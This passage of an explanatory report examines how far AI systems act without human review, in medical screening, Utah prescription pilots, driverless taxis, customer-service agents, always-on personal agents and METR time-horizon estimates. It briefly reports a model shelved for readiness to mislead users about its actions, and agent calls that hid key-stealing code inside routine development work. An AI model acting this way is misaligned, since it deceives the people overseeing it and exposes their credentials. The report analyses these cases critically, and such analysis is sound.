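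The 13 missed patients are worse off, because they go home with a negative result and nobody has a reason to look again until the next screening or until their sight changes. Repeating the screening every year limits the harm, since the disease usually develops slowly, but some patients will lose time they needed. A 13 percent chance of a miss may be worse than what a patient would have faced with a specialist, but it is much better than having no examination at all.

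The device can run alone largely because its positive results go to a human and its negative results are valid for only a year. Neither safeguard requires the software to be especially accurate.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to hand decisions about prescription renewals over to AI in stages. In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began using an AI system there to renew prescriptions, under an arrangement that temporarily waives some of the state's licensing rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

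A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the label, checks that the name matches hers, and searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had. If the answers fit the medical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

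Unlike a simple spam filter, the system must pass a request to a doctor if the records show a different dose, the patient's answers conflict or the case is medically complicated. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

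News reports describe these phases differently. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would mean many more checks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the second phase would involve only a 10 percent sample. The agreement supports neither version, although it allows the state to amend the plan in writing.

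In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot therefore provides little evidence so far about what happens after human review is removed.

### What the first five months showed

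In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal in 72 and sent 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other six. They thought the system was right to send 19 of the 28 requests to a doctor and overly cautious in sending the other nine.

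The nine overcautious cases took up a doctor's time and may have delayed a patient's medicine. The state's AI office was content with that, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes it as saying that it was not rushing to make the system less cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. As with a spam filter's threshold, any such adjustment risks letting more unsuitable renewals through.

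The six disagreements matter more, because those prescriptions would have gone out if no doctor had checked them. A second doctor reviewed them and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. If a recommendation counts as appropriate when either doctor accepted it, the agreement rate rises from 91 to 97 percent.

The higher figure is less informative than it looks. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. A fair test would also send a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved, and the second doctor would presumably question some of those too.

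The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, makes the better argument that the reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors differ on one case in ten, software can't match both every time. But agreement between doctors doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the patient. The reviewers all relied on the information the software had collected, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they could all approve the same bad renewal.

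The reviewing doctors also worked with Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

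Doctronic's published agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the system but sets no pass mark. Utah set one for a similar pilot by the company Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 before it moves to monthly sampling. Doctronic's 91 percent and 97 percent would both fail the first test, so its first five months would not have justified removing the doctors under the state's later standard. This doesn't show that Doctronic's system is worse than Legion's, because the two pilots cover different drugs and may count disagreements differently.

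### How much 250 checked cases can prove

Staged release is based on the assumption that a system that does well on early cases will also do well on later ones. Early cases provide weaker evidence for this when dangerous errors are rarer.

If doctors check n cases and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence (the "rule of three"). That upper limit is 1.2 percent for 250 cases and 0.24 percent for all 1,250 cases in the first two phases. At 0.24 percent, a system that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would make about 240 serious errors.

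Now suppose that one renewal in 10,000 would cause serious harm. The chance that at least one such case turns up among the first 1,250 is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,250 ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percent. The review would most likely finish without anyone seeing the problem. It can reveal a system that often misreads labels or forgets to ask about allergies, which is well worth knowing, but it can't rule out a rare disaster.

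The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the early ones, and Utah's list of drugs makes that doubtful. The original list of 192 entries included vitamin E and melatonin, but also apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. A mistaken renewal of vitamin E would rarely hurt anyone. The first 250 patients could easily include nobody taking flecainide, and the system would still move to the next phase for every drug on the list. Counting patients separately for each drug class, as Medical Economics described, would be safer.

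In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that they had learned of it only after it began. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal. That was a good argument in April, but it will no longer apply once the second phase begins. The department also said that the system must demonstrate consistent safety before that phase, so the move depends on results as well as on the number of patients.

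Some errors become harder to correct once doctors review renewals only after they are issued. A doctor who spots a bad renewal can cancel the remaining supply and call the patient, but the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks. In the third phase, nobody would look at 90 to 95 percent of renewals unless a patient or pharmacist complained.

TechTarget summarised a commentary on the pilot in which health-law scholar Michelle Mello raised a different worry. Once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny. If Doctronic changed the model after the first 250 patients, the doctors' earlier approvals would partly apply to software no longer in use. An obvious remedy would be to repeat some of the early review after each major change, but this would be expensive for a company that updates its model often.

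Utah has extended the approach to first prescriptions. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne treatment there, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The patient scans her face with a phone, and the software grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. A doctor checks each prescription before it goes out for the first 100 patients, and within about a week for the next 400. After that, a doctor checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month.

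Choosing a treatment is harder than renewing one, yet Nolla needs fewer checks. This makes sense if the amount of review depends on how much harm a mistake can do, since the most likely side effects of the acne products are redness, dryness and peeling. The state also seems to have learned from the earlier dispute, since Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

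Two other pilots announced the same day also begin with human review. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI, which will renew prescriptions for stable adults, and Expect Fitness, which will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. HealthDay reports that both need the regulators' written permission to reduce the review, so reaching a certain number of patients will not be enough.

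### Driverless taxis

Waymo carries passengers in several US cities in cars with nobody at the wheel. The software uses data from cameras, radar and laser sensors to decide how to steer, brake and accelerate many times a second, too often for a person to approve each decision.

When the car encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked road, it can send a remote worker a request for help. The worker might indicate which lane is open, but the software keeps driving, so a worker who sees a pedestrian step out cannot be relied on to brake in time.

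Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The company's own researchers made the comparison, but US regulators require companies to report crashes of such vehicles, so outsiders can check at least part of the data. Most of the systems in this section have no equivalent record.

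A traffic violation that hurts nobody can go unnoticed, whereas a crash leaves damage and witnesses. In late 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars passing buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and Waymo recalled its software to fix the fault. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet, though Waymo could correct them all with one update.

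Escalation works only if enough people are available to handle the doubtful cases, which can arrive all at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many self-driving cars requested remote confirmation at about the same time. The answers came too slowly, and some cars stood still in the street.

### Closed tickets and solved problems

Companies that sell AI customer-service agents usually advertise a resolution rate or a deflection rate. The deflection rate is the share of enquiries that never reach a human employee. The resolution rate is supposed to be the share that the agent settled, but the vendor decides what counts as settled.

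Intercom, for example, sells an agent called Fin and charges for each resolution. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. In 2025 the company claimed an average resolution rate of roughly two-thirds. The error rate can't be calculated from this figure, because the remaining third includes many conversations that Fin correctly passed to a person, and the two-thirds counted as resolved include an unknown number of failures.

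A customer may leave a conversation because she has her answer, or because she has given up, decided to telephone instead, or believed a wrong answer. In another invented example, an agent closes 650 of 1,000 conversations; 250 of those customers say they are satisfied and 400 leave without saying anything. If a quarter of those 400 still have their problem, the agent has solved 550 cases, but the dashboard shows 650. Deflection is an even weaker measure, because a company could raise it by removing its telephone number, without solving any more problems.

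A customer service conversation can count as resolved even when the chatbot's answer was wrong. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline refused the refund after he had bought the tickets and travelled, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him in 2024. He had no further questions on the day of the chat, so the conversation would have counted as resolved under a rule like Intercom's.

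Repeat contact is a better measure, because a customer whose problem remains will often come back. The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 percent. The fall in repeat enquiries was also a company's claim about itself, but it concerned what happened after the chat. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive acknowledged that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again. Klarna kept the assistant, but the high share of chats it had handled had not been a good guide to how well customers were served.

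### What the working systems have in common

| System | What goes in | What it decides | Doubtful cases | Published error figures, and who measured them | How an error comes to light | Whether it can be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud screening | Payment details and past use of the card | Approve or decline | Cardholder confirms the payment | Fraud of about 0.03% of value (European authorities); wrongly declined payments not included | Card fails, or customer sees a strange payment | Usually, by a second attempt or a refund |
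| Content moderation | Text, images, video | Remove, limit or leave up | Human moderator | Platforms' own estimates, with no common method | Appeals and user reports | Post can return, but may be out of date |
| Diabetic eye screening | Photographs of the retina | Refer, or screen again in a year | New photographs or referral | Misses 12.6% of disease; refers 10.5% of patients without it (manufacturer's trial, reviewed by the FDA) | Specialist finds false alarms; misses surface later | False alarms yes; late treatment only partly |
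| Utah renewals (doctors still approve each one) | Identity, drug label, records, patient's answers | Recommend renewal or pass to a doctor | Doctor | Doctors questioned 9% of recommended renewals (Doctronic's physicians) | Doctor's review, pharmacist or patient | Remaining supply yes; doses taken no |
| Driverless taxis | Cameras, radar, laser sensors | How to drive | Remote worker, or the car stops | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers (Waymo) | Crash reports, cameras, witnesses | Software yes; injuries no |
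| Customer-service agents | Customer's message and company records | Answer, act or close the request | Human employee | Resolution rates (vendors' claims), which are not error rates | Customer returns or complains | Refund often possible; advice already followed may not be |

The case for running without supervision is strongest for systems that make one limited decision repeatedly and whose mistakes usually reach someone who can recognise and correct them. For example, a customer whose payment is wrongly declined can confirm it, and a specialist can send home a healthy patient who was referred by mistake. The case is weaker for customer-service agents, even though their mistakes are often minor, because the usual measure of success includes customers who gave up.

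Driverless taxis are an exception to this pattern. Driving involves a long series of different decisions in a setting that nobody controls, and a fatal crash cannot be reversed. The argument for letting them run without a driver has to rest instead on a record over tens of millions of miles that people can compare with human driving. Waymo also used safety drivers for years before it removed them, and it still limits where its cars can go. Stopping the car when the system is uncertain is still safe only when the street behind it is clear.

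## How much AI agents now do on their own

Users can change an AI agent's task and how they supervise it from one day to the next, whereas an eye-screening device has one job and its maker decides in advance how people will supervise it. An office manager might approve every email an agent writes on Monday and let it send them without approval on Tuesday. Measuring how much agents do on their own therefore requires records of actual use, and most of those records belong to the companies that sell the agents.

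### A million tool calls

Some of the most detailed figures come from a study Anthropic published in February 2026, covering late 2025 and early 2026. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other firms build Claude models into their own products. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same job, so it assessed each call separately. The study also covered sessions of Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow the work from start to finish, but nearly all of that work was programming.

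Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they had Claude classify the calls. Claude read the instructions and conversation before each one and estimated, for example, whether a person was involved. The researchers checked its answers against internal data where they could.

About 73 percent of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or a rule that a human must approve certain actions. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

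"Involved in some way" is a much looser standard than human review, so these numbers don't show that agents are closely supervised. Someone who gives an agent a task and reads the result an hour later may well count as involved, even if she checked none of the steps in between.

The 73 percent could also be too high or too low. Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved in a call, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates users' posts handles a lot of text written by people who have no control over the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound, which would mean that at least 27 percent of the calls, or about 270,000, ran with nobody involved. But a customer's staff might review the finished work in software that Anthropic can't see, and those calls would look unsupervised in the data.

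The figure for irreversible actions is easy to misread because it is a share of calls, not jobs. If an agent answers each complaint in 50 calls, using 49 to look up orders and company rules and the last to send the reply, only 2 percent of its calls are irreversible, but every job includes one. Long programming jobs also lower the percentage because they add many repeated file edits to the sample.

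Humans were less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent for the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

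### Jobs that agents do alone

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences. A high autonomy score means the agent appears to be deciding for itself what to do, while a low one means it is following explicit instructions. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls.

| Kind of work | Autonomy | Risk |
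|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Installing bug fixes on live websites | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The scores are rough, and Anthropic recommends using them only to compare one kind of work with another. Still, the system checks, reminders and email alerts are much like spam filtering, because the agent repeats a small task many times and most mistakes do little harm. A needless reminder wastes a few seconds. An email monitor can do more damage by failing to report an urgent message, which the office manager may not discover for days, as can happen with a message in the spam folder.

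The cryptocurrency trades seem to contradict this pattern, but Anthropic could not tell whether the agents were trading real money. The riskiest group it listed, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, may not have involved real attacks either. In those calls, agents wrote hidden code to steal access keys and disguised it as ordinary development work, but Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests. It also left out any group with too few customers or calls, so a dangerous use at a single firm would not appear in the results.

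### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking for approval, in about 20 percent of sessions. People who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. New users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off.)

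The people who trust the agent most also interrupt it most, because they no longer approve each action in advance. If the agent is about to edit the wrong file, a new user who approves each action can refuse the request, which doesn't count as an interruption. An experienced user who has turned off approval requests catches the same mistake by stopping the edit after it starts, which adds to the interruption rate.

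Anthropic takes the higher rate of interruptions among experienced users as a sign that they are actively monitoring the work. This is plausible, especially since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more corrections however they were supervised. The rise in auto-approval has other possible causes. Some new users probably approve every action manually only because that is the default, and people who dislike the agent may give up long before their 750th session, which leaves the more trusting users in the data.

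The interruption rate also gives little evidence of whether users were supervising the agent during the other 91 percent of turns. A user who didn't interrupt may have watched the agent and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching.

Claude Code sometimes stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for confirmation before acting. These questions give users some control even after they have turned off approval requests, but only when the model stops to ask.

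### The always-on agents of autumn 2026

A programmer normally has to give Claude Code a task before it does anything. In the autumn of 2026, several large companies launched consumer and workplace agents that also look for tasks themselves. The user connects her email, calendar and other services, and the agent keeps running in the company's data centre after she closes the app.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September and later in Britain. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that once a user has connected her email, Muse can review it unasked and tell her about anything important. Before sending an email or buying something, Muse shows her exactly what it will do and waits for her approval. She must approve every purchase, but she can let Muse do other tasks without asking each time and choose how long that permission lasts. An office manager could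 therefore apparently give Muse standing permission to send email, and a supplier could then receive a reply that no human had seen.

Muse also does some "low-risk" tasks without the user's approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. A separate agent checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted. Meta warned that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though it expects the safeguards to make them rarer and less damaging.

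OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as agents that take on ongoing responsibility, while the user sets their goals and decides what they may do on their own. When a dot has no assigned task, it reads through the connected apps for ways to help. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, the dot's tools are read-only during this background research, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. This protection is stronger than an instruction not to send anything, because it works even if the model misunderstands or ignores the instruction.

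OpenAI gave the example of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot noticed this and prepared the invoice without being asked, then got the tester's approval before sending it to the publication.

OpenAI's Dots have built-in rules about when to act and when to ask. Users can add their own rules to allow an action, require approval for it or block it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026). Some users may therefore supervise their dots much more closely than others. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reported that some sensitive steps, including changing a password and permanently deleting data, need the user's explicit consent.

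In October, Anthropic opened a US waiting list for a trial version of Claude Duet, an AI agent for professionals and small businesses. Duet sends a briefing each morning, drafts replies for the user to review and checks the user's accounts every few hours. In an announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic said it had designed Duet to get the user's permission before deleting or signing anything, paying anyone or sending a message. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Duet may not trade securities or move money between accounts even with the user's approval, and only the user can mark a task as complete.

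Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Autopilot compete in the same market. By default, Muse and Duet read, search and draft without asking, but wait for a person's approval before they send or pay for anything. They therefore handle outgoing email much as Gmail's drafting assistant does, except that they can also decide that a reply is needed.

Approval settings can't catch every kind of failure. Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misjudge how urgent something is, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* adds that it can miss updates between checks. If it overlooks a supplier's deadline, it takes no action and so never requests the office manager's approval. She is worse off than before if she has stopped reading her own email because she relies on the agent to read it.

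Users also depend on agents' own reports of what they have done. OpenAI shelved a more powerful model the day before it launched Dots, saying the model had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. Dots run on an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Meta says that Muse keeps a full record of its actions and lets users watch it browse the web, so they have more to check than the agent's own summary.

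Companies can let agents act more independently when dealing with customers. OpenAI sells Presence for jobs such as resolving billing problems and supporting insurance claims. Its agents take approved kinds of action in company systems and pass a case to a person when the company's rules require it. A firm can set the rules once and leave individual cases to the agent, which is closer to how a mail provider runs a spam filter than to how the office manager runs Duet.

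### What user numbers reveal

Many people have tried the new agents. The outside research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Downloads don't show how many people connected an email account or gave the agent permission to send anything.

OpenAI said in September that more than 35 million people a week used its programming agent Codex and ChatGPT Work. Business Standard compared this with about 5 million weekly users in June, but the June figure covers only Codex, so the sevenfold increase comes partly from counting a second product.

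People who are willing to use an agent won't necessarily let it act unsupervised. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. A rule that Muse must ask before every purchase may reflect what customers will accept as much as what the agent can do.

Surveys of people who build agents can help check the companies' own data. Anthropic's study cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues that found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by humans. This finding agrees with the February figures, but the survey is even older.

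A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, put average use of the tool at 20 hours a week. That is a lot of work to supervise closely, but the data again come from the company that sells the tool and concern programming.

By December 2026, the February study was ten months old and described a period before Muse, Dots and Duet existed. An automated classifier can now also approve Claude Code's actions. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reported that the same classifier approves many of Duet's. People may therefore approve a smaller share of actions than they did in February, but counts of users and downloads don't measure the size of any drop.

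### Could agents handle more freedom?

Anthropic concluded from its study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". The Decoder noted that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar argument. All three companies sell AI, and they tend to sell more of it when agents run longer. If an agent sends a customer the wrong price, however, the firm that deployed it bears most of the cost. Their claim about autonomy could still be true, but it needs good evidence.

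Anthropic's evidence includes the length of Claude Code's longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump with each new model if ability alone set the limit. This is decent evidence that users' habits and product design also matter, but it doesn't show that the agent would succeed if left alone even longer. The median turn remained short, at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

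Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes could have happened without an overhang, in which agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. People may have given the agent more freedom only as it improved and needed less correction. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees probably know its abilities better than most customers do.

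Anthropic compared the 99.9th percentile of agents' working time, which it put at about 42 minutes in this comparison, with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and the agent may work much faster. If an agent could do a five-hour job in 42 minutes, the apparent gap would disappear. A user who doesn't plan to check the result would also want the agent to succeed far more than half the time.

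Programming agents could probably work with somewhat less supervision than they get now, since a user gains little safety from approving every command that only reads a file. The case for less supervision is much weaker for payments or email to customers. Anthropic's own design for Duet is cautious about both, and forbids transfers between accounts even when the user wants them. That caution could partly come from fear of lawsuits, but it could also reflect the risk that a single bad transfer costs more than the agent saves in a year.

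A better test would give agents similar tasks under different degrees of supervision and count the mistakes in the finished work, including those found weeks later. If the auto-approved work were no worse, users would have good reason to approve fewer actions manually. Anthropic's argument relies on how long agents run and how often people step in, and both can change without the work getting better.

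## Why success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that works for longer has more chances to make a mistake, and because its steps build on one another, a single wrong step can spoil the whole job. A spam filter avoids this problem because every message is a separate job. If it sorts 99 percent of 1,000 messages correctly, it misfiles ten, and the other 990 still reach the right folder.

### Multiplying the steps

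In the simplest model, a job has n steps, and each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it. If nobody repairs an error, the job succeeds only when every step does:

P(job succeeds) = p^n.

Suppose an agent answers a complaint in 50 tool calls and gets each call right 99 percent of the time. It will handle only about 60 percent of complaints correctly. If the job takes 100 calls, the figure falls to 37 percent.

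| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To succeed on 99 percent of 100-step jobs, an agent needs a per-step success rate of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99 percent. That is about one error in 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for an agent with a 99 percent per-step success rate.

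The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent would be hard to notice in any single action, but it raises success on a 100-step job from 37 to 90 percent.

The formula is hard to apply to real work because nobody can say how many steps a job has. Reading an email and finding the order number in it could be one step or three. Researchers therefore tend to measure a job's length by how long a person takes to do it.

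### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. The agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

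METR fits a curve to these scores that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time on a logarithmic scale. It can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h, the formula gives one half. For an 80 percent horizon, METR reads the same curve at 0.8 instead.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs. The two hours are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who knows the project would, because METR's professionals start each task with little background.

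### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it has got. Its success rate would then halve with each further stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

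The p^n model can also be stated in terms of task length, without counting steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts every other horizon from the 50 percent one. The 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long, and the 99 percent horizon about one seventieth as long. When Ord wrote, the best AI system METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given how noisy the data were.

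Newer models fit the prediction less well. The horizons below come from METR's current suite, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* listed them in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon the half-life model predicts | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon divided by its 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
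| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. If Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon is taken as "at least 16 hours", the ratio of its 80 percent horizon to its 50 percent horizon is at most 0.19. On METR's older suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, so the ratio depends a good deal on the choice of tasks.

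The half-life prediction falls within METR's margin of error for most of these models individually, but all six ratios are below 0.32. The models attempted the same tasks, so these aren't six independent tests, but the ratios suggest that the half-life model overestimates success on short tasks.

Assuming that an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task may underestimate its success on long tasks. Under that assumption, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded on 46 percent of its own researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of tasks twice as long (iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Squaring 46 percent gives only 21 percent. In March the two rates were 23 and 13 percent, and squaring 23 percent gives 5 percent. However, the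 researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they may have given agents only the more suitable of the long ones.

### Hard tasks and hard minutes

The half-life model treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult, but their difficulty varies. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

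OpenAI's success rates vary just as much with the kind of work. Its agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring a model's training, but in only 25 percent when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to produce the low ratios in the table. In an invented example, half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent follows Ord's model exactly within each group. Across all tasks, its 50 percent horizon is about 3 hours and its 80 percent horizon is about 40 minutes. The ratio is 0.22 because the hard tasks bring average success below 80 percent early on, while the easy tasks keep it from falling steeply later.

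Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. By 2026 he had given up the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents' rates of failure "systematically decline as the task goes on". *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a time-horizon curve cannot establish such a decline. The curve compares different tasks, so it can look the same whether the failure rate falls during each task or some tasks are easier than others.

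Zhao then compared how often an agent succeeded twice on the same task with how often it succeeded once. In METR's older data, the results for five leading models were evidence against a falling failure rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that long tasks are no more likely to be hard than short ones.

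The disagreement matters to the office manager, who could watch the agent closely at the start and then leave it alone if failure became less likely as a job went on. Nobody has shown that it does, so a good first hour is weak evidence that the fourth will go well.

If differences between tasks matter most, an agent's record on the particular job a user wants done is more useful to know than its average horizon. An agent with a long horizon may fail every time at one ten-minute task, and an agent with a modest horizon may do another reliably.

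### Why unattended work needs 99 percent or more

A 50 percent horizon is sensible for comparing models, because 50 percent is the easiest success rate to measure, but it is a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised. If an agent does 1,000 jobs a week and half of them fail, someone has to check all 1,000 to find the failures. At an 80 percent success rate, 200 jobs still fail. At 99 percent, ten fail, and a firm might be able to fix those as customers complain, provided that none of them is very costly.

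METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, so the next table extrapolates one for Mythos Preview in two ways. The first uses the half-life model. The second uses the type of curve METR uses, drawn through Mythos Preview's 50 and 80 percent horizons.

| Required success | Half-life model | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 17.4 hours |
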